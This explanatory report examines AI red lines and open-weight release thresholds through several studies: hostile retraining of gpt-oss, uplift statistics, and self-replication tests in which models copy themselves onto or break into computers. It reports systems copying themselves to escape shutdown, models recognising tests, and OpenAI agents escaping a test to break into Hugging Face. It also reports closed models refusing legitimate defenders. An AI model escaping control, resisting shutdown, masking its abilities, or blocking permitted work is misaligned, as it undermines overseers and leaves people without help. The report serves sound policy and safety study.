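Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made a different case for openness to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, arguing by video that defenders need open models.

Delangue's evidence came from his own company, Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. When the company's security staff asked closed models for help, safeguards that could not tell defenders from attackers blocked their requests, according to *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). The staff turned instead to Nvidia's version of GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), whose chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines two years earlier.

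The refusals are understandable because a person investigating a break-in may need to show a model the attacker's malicious code and ask how it works, and an attacker might ask the same thing. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the staff ran GLM 5.2 on their own computers to analyse more than 17,000 logs left by the attack. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Delangue told her. He also pointed out that attackers ignore safeguards.

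Delangue told the Council that the greatest danger was "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning unequal access. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he was worried about three gaps: between attackers and defenders, between a few companies and the rest, and between a few countries and the rest. On this view, withholding weights is itself risky, because it leaves most of the world's hospitals, banks and small businesses dependent on a handful of companies for their defence.

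Some governments share the concern. At the same meeting, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) read this as criticism of American export controls on chips or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. She also noted that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had brought the Council demands for extensive testing that a few rich companies could meet most easily.

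Delangue had a commercial interest in what he said. His business is built around open models, and Nvidia had agreed three weeks earlier to buy it for about $12.9 billion, as Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Nvidia's chips run both open and closed models, so it has reason to want more of both. Closed developers have an interest too, since delays would hold back cheaper competitors. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused them of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". These interests don't settle who is right about safety. The Next Web called Delangue an interested party but found it harder to dispute that American closed models caused the breach and refused to help investigate it, and that a Chinese open model did the investigation.

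The case does show that safeguards on closed models can hinder defence when it is urgent. It also shows a limit of any release threshold. A rule about publishing weights would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had not published the weights of the models behind it. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter in AI educator Andrew Ng's newsletter, stressed the contrast with the idea that open models are the dangerous ones.

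But one incident isn't enough to show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face had a skilled security team and computers powerful enough to run a large model. A small clinic has neither, so it may gain nothing from a public model that a criminal gang can use against it. Defenders need a model that will read malicious code, but not everyone has to have that model. The developers whose safeguards blocked Hugging Face could have recognised it as a legitimate defender and switched them off for it.

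The London signers had proposed something close to this three months before the attack. They wanted developers to give "validated defenders" early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. In the biology section, they also asked developers to get better at distinguishing legitimate from malicious use, which the closed models failed to do in July. If developers carried out the proposal well, it would address much of Delangue's complaint, but not all of it. Defenders would still need permission, and a company might be attacked before it had been validated.

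### Would a delay have hurt Hugging Face?

Z.ai released GLM 5.2 in mid-June, about a month before Hugging Face needed it. Forlini cites reports that it was on a par with leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might well have reached a threshold for hacking ability if one had existed. A two-month delay would have kept the weights from being public in July.

Hugging Face could then have tried an older open model, which might have been good enough for reading logs. Or it could have asked Z.ai for early access as a validated defender, which would have meant a Chinese company vetting an American one, possibly with both governments involved. If Z.ai had offered the model only on its own servers, Hugging Face would also have had to send Z.ai records of the break-in, which could include passwords and other secrets. A private copy of the weights would have avoided this, but each private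 copy adds another that someone could steal or leak.

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the London text, as did Bengio and Stuart Russell (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). Senior Chinese scientists therefore accepted that the release of a very capable open model may have to wait, even though Chinese companies make some of the best open models. The Western signers accepted that the wait might end, and that defenders should get the model first. Neither group had to agree that openness in general makes AI safer or more dangerous.

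The agreement is real but narrow. Someone who wants open weights could sign believing that most delays would last a few weeks, while someone who distrusts them might expect some delays never to end. They would discover how much they disagreed only when a developer asked for permission to publish. For a model like GLM 5.2, they would have to weigh the attacks a delay might prevent against the defenders it would leave without help, and what they signed gives them no way to do that.

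## How could a red line become a test that decides a release?

The scientists left the hardest part of setting a release threshold to others. Before anyone can use a red line to decide a release, someone has to specify the harm, the abilities a model would need to cause it, how to test for those abilities, and what should happen given the result.

### From a danger to a decision

Suppose a regulator worries that criminals will shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. This is a *threat scenario*. The scenario should specify who the attackers are, because a gang without expert hackers would need much more help from a model than an intelligence agency would.

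The regulator then works out which ability the gang lacks. The gang can probably trick a nurse into opening a harmful email without AI, but it may not know how to get from the nurse's computer to the servers that hold the patient records. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls such abilities "bottleneck capabilities" because the harm depends on them most directly. Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote the framework together and published it in November 2026.

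Engineers could test for the missing ability by building a copy of a hospital's network and counting how often the model reaches the records in 20 attempts. The count depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails when someone simply asks may succeed with better tools, more time or further training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release.

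The regulator also needs a cut-off. Suppose its advisers think the gang would become a serious threat if the model succeeded in 10 of the 20 attempts. A careful regulator would set the cut-off lower, perhaps at 5, because testers miss things and people find better ways to use a model once they have it. A model could also score below the cut-off by luck. One that would succeed a quarter of the time in the long run has about a 41% chance of succeeding in 4 or fewer of 20 attempts. Running 200 attempts would make the measurement more reliable, but the regulator would still have to choose the safety margin.

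The last component is the decision rule. It might require a developer whose model reaches the cut-off to keep the weights private for 90 days, let the makers of hospital software use the model to find flaws, and then repeat the test. Without such a rule, the developer would have no obligation to act on a worrying score.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

The developer of a closed model can test it as sold, with refusals, filters and account checks in place, but an open-weight developer has to assume that someone will remove them. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for everyone, so most users don't need to know how to do it themselves.

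OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025, is an example of a tougher test. Developers of earlier open models tended to report how often a model refused dangerous requests. In that study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that such figures describe only the version the developer releases. Some developers published even less. Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta had recently released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

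The OpenAI researchers played the attacker, using the larger of the two models. They imagined a technically skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing and train a finished model further, but could not build one as good from scratch.

They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them but kept its general abilities. Then they trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find mistakes that another model had inserted. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on puzzles from hacking competitions.

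On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the hostile training it beat the human experts. A regulator who saw only the zero would not have known what the model could do once retrained. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which is closer to the practical work a novice would need help with.

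OpenAI used the results to judge both the model's absolute danger and how much danger its release would add. Its threshold for absolute danger is "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice enough real help to create a known biological threat. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach this level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On nearly every biology test, it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High. OpenAI released the weights after also finding that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests.

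The finding about other open models holds for gpt-oss as released, without a browser, but after the hostile training gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in the comparison. Wallace and colleagues had not given the other models the same training, however, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. A fair comparison would retrain every model, which would cost much more.

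The study is also relevant to the London signers' request for pre-training data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved several collections of biology-related text, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. Halving a collection is much milder than removing it, and Tse and colleagues cite later studies in which filtered models strongly resisted hostile retraining. Still, a developer can't count filtering as a safeguard until someone has tested the filtered model.

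OpenAI set the threshold, ran the main tests and made the decision. A non-profit called SecureBio helped with further biology tests, but no outsider could have stopped the release.

### What developers have done since

Tse and colleagues say developers should not release a model's weights openly until they have tested it under hostile fine-tuning. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights, because questioning a model shows only the minimum it can do, and an attacker with the weights may get more out of it.

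Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is close to what the London signers had asked for four months earlier. Tse and colleagues describe the order of events but give no score that would have made Z.ai keep the weights private.

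DeepSeek paid an outside tester, Concordia AI, to assess its V4 Pro 0813 model and had no power to change or veto the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI tested the model with and without additional guardrails. Attempts to trick the model into misbehaving lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and the guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points. Since anyone who runs the downloaded weights can leave the guardrails off, the scores without them are the ones that matter for an open release.

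Even those scores may make the model look safer than it is. Concordia AI tested it only through an API, the connection through which paying customers use a model, so it did not do the hostile retraining that its own framework recommends. It also found that the model often recognised some of the standard tests. A test that decides a release has to come before it, but if the 0813 in the model's name is a date, the public saw the results more than three months after that date.

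### Chinese and Western thresholds

China's most developed set of thresholds is in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 and updated to version 2.0 a year later. The laboratory also co-hosted the 2025 IDAIS meeting. In the framework, red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines" give early warning that a model is approaching one. The idea of yellow lines had appeared in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), three months after the scientists proposed very similar early-warning thresholds in Venice.

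In the first version, one biological red line was "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the suggested tests included two public sets of questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A score on these questions is precise, but it doesn't by itself show whether a model has lowered those barriers in a real laboratory. Public questions are also easy to train on, and OpenAI's researchers used material from both sets in the hostile training of gpt-oss.

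The companion framework for open weights uses the lines from version 2.0 and sets a release decision for each zone. In the green zone, where even maliciously altered copies pose a broadly acceptable risk, the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, it may release the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, it suspends the release. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as crossing a line at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can misuse it and the developer can't intervene.

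They don't say how much lower. They recommend a "holistic judgment" of four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do at worst, and how well society could withstand the harm. All four are relevant, but a country with good hospitals and well-defended networks could reasonably judge a model safe when its neighbour judges it dangerous, and once the weights were released, criminals in both countries could download them. A foreign government would also find it hard to check whether such a judgement was honest.

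In the West, companies write their own thresholds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese. For each Beijing line, the table shows the nearest match in the Chinese framework and in the 2025 policies of three leading Western developers.

| Beijing red line | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2026 | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
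|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Loss of control | AI research (improvement only) | AI self-improvement | AI research (improvement only) |
| Power seeking | Loss of control | No threshold | No threshold | No direct match |
| Assisting weapon development | Biological and chemical risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biological and chemical risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
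| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | Monitored, without a formal threshold | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Deception | Loss of control | No threshold | No threshold | Reasoning that could undermine human control |

The match is closest for weapons and cyberattacks, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise finds triggers for both in nearly all published company policies. There is much less agreement on power seeking and deception. The Chinese framework also covers large-scale manipulation, which is not on the Beijing list. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), developers must always consider four risks under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: large-scale manipulation, loss of control, cyber offence and weapons of mass destruction.

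A shared category is still far from a shared threshold. OpenAI's "High" rating depends on "meaningful" help to novices, which is about as vague as the Beijing signers' "substantially". The European code calls for "clear and measurable thresholds", but the developers that sign it set their own, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records.

What happens when a model crosses a line matters just as much. According to the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known kinds of weapon. Customers can still use the model because a closed developer can respond with filters and monitoring. If an open-weight developer's model crossed the same threshold, the only equivalent response would be to keep the weights private.

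Companies can also change their own rules. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally in February 2026. This supports the London signers' preference for a legal compact. Western developers are also not always more careful than Chinese ones. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: America's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral.

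### More dangerous than what?

Many thresholds for weapons depend on uplift, the extra help a model gives over a stated baseline. One way to measure it is as a ratio:

**uplift = success rate with the new model ÷ success rate with the baseline**

Here is a hypothetical example. Researchers ask novices to complete a difficult piece of laboratory work, and give different groups different tools.

| Tools | Success rate | Uplift of the new model over these tools |
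|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | 5% | 15 ÷ 5 = 3 |
| The internet and existing open models | 8% | 15 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.9 |
| The internet and the new model | 15% | – |

Suppose the rule is to withhold the weights of any model with an uplift of 2 or more. The developer must keep the weights private if the baseline is the internet alone, but is allowed to publish them if the baseline includes existing open models. Two governments using different baselines could therefore agree to the same cut-off, accept the same experiment and reach opposite decisions.

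Both baselines are legitimate. Comparing the model with the internet alone shows how much AI as a whole has helped the novices, while comparing it with existing open models shows the *marginal risk*, which is what this release adds. If a model only offers what people can already download, withholding it protects almost nobody, and Tse and colleagues accept that its added risk is minimal. They also complain that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against existing tools.

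A ratio alone also doesn't show how common success is, so a regulator might set a cut-off for the difference in success rates as well. Here the difference is 10 percentage points against the internet and 7 against existing open models.

Then there is the number of people in the experiment. Suppose each group has 76, so that about 11 people succeed with the new model and about 4 with the internet alone. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one experiment to another, is

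√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 76 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured 10 points, from about 1 point to about 19. The model might make hardly any difference, or it might help nearly one novice in five. A similar calculation gives an interval for the ratio from about 1 to about 9, and the cut-off of 2 is well inside it.

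Larger experiments would help but would be expensive. With the same success rates, each group would need almost 600 people before the whole interval for the ratio lay above 2. The measured uplift over existing open models is 1.9, and showing that the true figure is below 2 would take around 16,000 people per group. No developer is going to run a laboratory study with 32,000 novices before each release.

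When results are this uncertain, the burden of proof could easily affect more releases than the exact cut-off would. The Beijing signers' rule puts that burden on developers, so they must withhold the weights if the interval runs from 1 to 9.

Developers can avoid some of the expense by testing the model without novices. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI mostly used sets of questions, which are quick to run and give steadier scores. But these scores are less relevant, because a model that answers well may still be of little use to a beginner doing lab work.

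### How each release raises the baseline

The baseline in a marginal-risk rule also changes over time, because it includes every model already released. In the example, novices succeed 8% of the time with existing open models. A new model raises this to 15%, an uplift of 1.9, and the next two raise it to 28% and then 52%. Each uplift is just under 2, so the rule allows all three releases. After the third, more than half the novices succeed, over ten times as many as with the internet alone.

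Tse and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation and suggest that developers review the trend from time to time. A stricter remedy would be to freeze the baseline at the tools available on a certain date, or to add a fixed ceiling, such as a 20% success rate, that no release may exceed, regardless of what other tools are available. The model that reached 28% would then stay private.

A fixed ceiling makes sense only if nearly every developer able to reach it obeys. If one company ignored it and published a model that took novices to 28%, a second company with an equally capable model would still have to keep its own weights private, although criminals could already download the rival's. The second company would lose customers and defenders would lose a useful tool, with little gain in safety.

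This is already an international problem. The three open models that OpenAI tested as baselines for gpt-oss were all Chinese: DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Chinese releases helped to justify an American one, and the next Chinese developer could then cite gpt-oss as well. When Concordia AI assessed DeepSeek's model, it compared it with two Chinese models and one from OpenAI. Under a purely marginal rule, each country's releases would make it easier for the other to approve its own.

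### One measure for every danger?

All these difficulties come from testing for particular dangers. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a simpler basis for agreement. Leading developers would accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

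Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

**perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)**

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, the same as if it chose at random among 20 equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity because they give higher probabilities to the words that actually come next in real text.

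The measure is attractive for an international agreement because it is cheap, needs no novices or dangerous laboratory work, and doesn't require governments to agree on a threat scenario first. They would still have to agree on a text that no developer could have used in training, and on how to split it into pieces, since models do this differently.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks rather than from predicting text. A developer close to the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and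 keep improving the model in other ways.

Kaplan's objection is especially serious for open weights. OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss more dangerous in biology, and that training did not require the model to get better at predicting ordinary text. An attacker could do the same to a model that was well within a perplexity limit before release. Perplexity could also fail to reflect the benefit of data filtering, because a model trained without virology papers may predict newspapers and novels as well as one trained with them.

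Perplexity might still be useful as a first screen. Tests for particular dangers only find dangers somebody has thought of, whereas a sharp improvement in general prediction could prompt a regulator to examine a model more closely. The Beijing signers had suggested using compute in a similar way, to decide which training runs developers must register. Kaplan's figures are a reason not to rely on compute alone. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the world's most capable, and outsiders had usually overestimated the compute used.

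## Has the autonomous replication line been crossed?

Since at least 2024, AI models have been able to copy themselves onto a computer that somebody gives them. In 2026, several also broke into test computers and left working AI models on them. No model in the experiments described here found computers on the open internet, paid its own costs and kept its copies running while people tried to remove them. The Beijing signers ruled out copying "without explicit human approval and assistance", but they didn't say how much a model must do alone to cross the line.

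### The Fudan announcements

Nine months after the Beijing meeting, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed this line. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), reports tests of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters. The team connected each model to a *scaffold*, a program that lets a model plan, type commands and read the results, and told it to start a second copy of itself on the same computer. A trial succeeded if the copy worked like the original and ran separately from it. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five, and neither model ever refused.

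The models had a lot of help, since their weights and the scaffold's code were already on a computer powerful enough to run both copies. They still made some odd mistakes. In one failed trial, the system shut down its own model while trying to resolve a suspected conflict between programs.

Pan and colleagues also described a system that copied itself to escape a shutdown. This is less alarming than it sounds, because they had added code that detected the shutdown signal and instructed the model to copy itself first.

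The team's second, much larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models in ten trials each, and this time the copy had to run on a separate virtual computer. The researchers supplied that computer, the login details and the start-up scripts. They withheld the step-by-step instructions and some of the necessary software, so the model had to work out what was missing. Eleven models succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in 70% of trials. One of the eleven had only 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The paper gives that model's success rate as 10% in one place and 30% in another.

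Some of the other 21 models may have been capable, because a model that succeeds in one trial in ten on average has about a 35% chance of failing ten in a row.

In another experiment, some systems working on an unrelated task found signs that people planned to shut them down, and they copied themselves without being explicitly told to. This is closer to what the Beijing signers feared, although the researchers had designed the situation to test for this behavior.

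Both Fudan studies used open-weight models because a closed model would have to steal its own weights before it could make an independent copy of itself. It can copy the software around it, but its weights stay on the developer's servers, so the copy stops working when the developer switches the original off. Publishing the weights removes that obstacle, which matters for release decisions.

### Getting a computer and keeping it

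In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a benchmark that separately tests the skills a model would need to replicate in the world. These include getting money and computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping access to that machine. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in late 2025 did well at the early stages of replication but struggled at the later ones.

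Models' average success rate on AISI's replication tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, as Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports. AISI still thought models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions" and had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to replicate.

A score of 60% can coexist with that verdict because a model has to get through every stage. Here are two hypothetical models with the same average:

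| Stage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Getting money | 60% | 95% |
| Getting computing power | 60% | 95% |
| Installing a working copy | 60% | 45% |
| Keeping access | 60% | 5% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |
| All four in a row | 13% | 2% |

The last row multiplies the four rates, which assumes that success at one stage doesn't affect the odds of success at the next. Model B is more like the models AISI tested. It does well at the early stages and poorly at the late ones, so its average success rate makes it look much more dangerous than it is.

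The Fudan and AISI researchers therefore reached different conclusions largely because they tested different things. The Fudan team tested roughly whether a model could copy itself onto computers already provided for it. AISI also tested whether a model could find and pay for computers itself, and keep running if their owner tried to remove it. Success at copying does not show that a model can do these other things.

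Pan and colleagues had another explanation for finding more danger than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reported minimal risk from their own models. They suspected that the companies had not drawn out their models' full ability, and had published too little about their scaffolds for anyone to check. They may have been partly right, but the two kinds of test would not be equivalent even with a better scaffold.

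In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the case for autonomous replication "speculative" because the Fudan and AISI evidence conflicted. But their review covers models only up to mid-2025, and researchers have since run harder tests on much better models.

### Breaking in

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In its tests, a model had to break into a target computer without being given access, install a working AI model there and pass the task on to it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the rate for Anthropic's models had been 6% a year earlier, and the rate for OpenAI's had risen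 from 0% to 33%.

Palisade's researchers still gave the models some help by telling them to replicate and choosing vulnerable computers with suitable hardware, according to the website Live in the Future. Claude's weights are also secret, so it presumably installed a different, open-weight model rather than a copy of itself. The Beijing line also covers creating systems of "similar" ability, but a weaker model might not qualify.

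Five months later, Anthropic researchers tested open-weight models. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 could complete the whole process in simplified tests. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), the researchers planted a self-copying program on one of eight simulated machines, and GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four out of five trials. Smaller models managed many of the steps but could not carry them out in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Such models might then spread across cheap household devices, although slowly.

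Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers had instructed the programs to spread and left the target machines without passwords. Nolan reports that others in the industry were also doubtful. Kurtzer's objection is a fair criticism of any claim that AI is about to overrun the internet. It is weaker against the general trend, because the models in the Palisade study did have to break in, and some real household devices are badly secured.

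The tests on simulated networks also suggest that a model with a low success rate may still replicate. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that a model running on a single graphics chip spread through an isolated test network, even though individual attacks often failed, because surviving copies kept attacking. Model B in the table has a 2% chance of completing all four stages in one attempt, but about a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 independent attempts. A model that can break into computers also doesn't need to rent them, so it might be able to replicate even if it is bad at earning money.

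GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, had been public for about four months when Anthropic's researchers reported their results. Even if a regulator had decided that passing such a test crossed the line, the finding would have come too late to affect the release.

### Self-improvement under human direction

The Beijing line also rules out a system that can improve itself, or create systems at least as capable, without human approval and assistance. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, so current models were already doing much of the work of building the next ones.

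METR measured how good models are at this kind of work by their *time horizon*, the length of task they complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

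Models were weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research depends on this kind of judgement, since researchers must decide which questions are worth months of computing time.

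METR also spent several months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't properly check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

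Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that an OpenAI employee described a largely automated process for training experimental models, in which AI systems run experiments "as directed by humans". The Beijing line does not help much in deciding whether this counts as self-improvement. On a lenient reading, OpenAI has not crossed the line, because people approve the work and provide some of the ideas. On the same reading, it would not cross the line even if AI did 99% of the research and progress became ten times as fast, as long as a manager still chose the direction.

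Approval can also become a formality. Suppose a company's AI systems propose 1,000 changes to their code each day, and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes about 83 hours, which is a full day's work for ten or eleven people. If the systems start proposing 2,000 changes a day and the company hires nobody, the reviewers have only two and a half minutes for each. Their approval would still be explicit, but the Beijing text sets no minimum for how much they must understand.

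The word "assistance" probably still marks a real distinction in 2026, because METR's tests suggest that people contribute judgement the models lack. But help comes in degrees, and the red line only distinguishes between some help and none. A company could move from mostly human to almost fully automated research without the assistance ever stopping.

Anthropic uses a different threshold, based on the speed of progress. Under its July 2026 policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities advance, or the company expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The published estimate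 of the speedup is about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, so it doesn't settle whether the threshold has been met.

Anthropic's staff may not be able to settle the question by introspection either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* rejected the company's earlier reassurance as inadequately supported, partly because a survey of how staff used the model was small and poorly framed.

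Speed is still a better measure than approval, since it tracks what people are worried about. But it describes a company over many months, including its computers and researchers, whereas a release decision concerns one set of weights. Someone who downloads a model that is excellent at AI research would still need an enormous amount of computing power to build a rival to the best models, so the release would mainly benefit other large developers and governments. That could intensify the race between the United States and China, but it is a different danger from misuse by a criminal with a laptop, and a delay of a few months would do little about it. The case for holding back the weights would be stronger if the model could cheaply retrain existing open models to be more dangerous.

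### After release, anyone can approve

The approval clause makes some sense for a closed model, because the developer controls who can give it instructions and can withhold approval for copying. If the model copies itself anyway, the developer's control has failed badly.

Suppose the developer publishes the weights of a model that copies itself only when a person tells it to. A criminal downloads it, supplies the first computer and types the instruction. The model then spreads to thousands of strangers' machines without crossing the red line, because the criminal gave the explicit human approval and assistance that the clause requires. The signers never said whose approval counts, so the clause doesn't protect anyone in this case.

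The red line could have required approval from the owner of every computer involved. That would distinguish a malicious program from the routine work of engineers, who start and stop copies of a model all day as demand changes. But it would still fail as a condition for releasing model weights, because a model can't reliably tell who owns a machine, and users can train it to stop asking for approval.

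Approving a goal is also hard to distinguish from approving a copy made to achieve it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report based on the Chinese framework, includes a test of whether an AI agent will copy itself to keep a service running when an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down to save resources. Copying itself would be a sensible way for the agent to do its job, but its employer might well say afterwards that nobody had approved the copying.

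This kind of test matters less for open weights, because someone who wants a model to spread can instruct it to. The Fudan, Palisade and Anthropic researchers all gave their models such instructions in their main experiments, so their results are reasonable evidence of what a malicious user could make AI do, but poor evidence of whether it will escape on its own initiative.

### Measuring spread instead

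Regulators deciding on an open release should therefore drop the approval clause and assume that someone will tell the model to copy itself. They should remove the model's learned refusals before testing and record everything the testers give it. A result such as "the model copied itself in 70% of trials" means little without knowing whether the model had the login details.

They should then measure whether copies would spread faster than people could remove them. Epidemiologists ask a similar question about a disease, and the same simple formula works here:

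**R = new copies each copy makes per day × days an average copy survives**

The number of copies grows if R is above 1, and the copies die out if it is below 1. Suppose each copy makes a new one every four days. If defenders usually find and remove a copy after two days, R is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the copies die out. If defenders take ten days, R is 2.5, and the number of copies grows.

The formula covers the stages that AISI found hardest for models, because a copy that can't keep its access doesn't survive long enough to multiply. It also suits the kind of delay that the London signers proposed, because testers can measure R again after device makers have fixed some of the security flaws.

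A model's size matters as well as its skill. The largest models need data centres, where operators might notice them, while a small model can run on far more machines. A small open model could therefore be more dangerous by this measure than a much more capable one. The London signers asked for delays at frontier levels of hacking ability, so their threshold might not cover it. Because GLM-5.2 is already public, another model of the same size and ability would add little risk, but one that did the same things on a cheap household device would add a lot.

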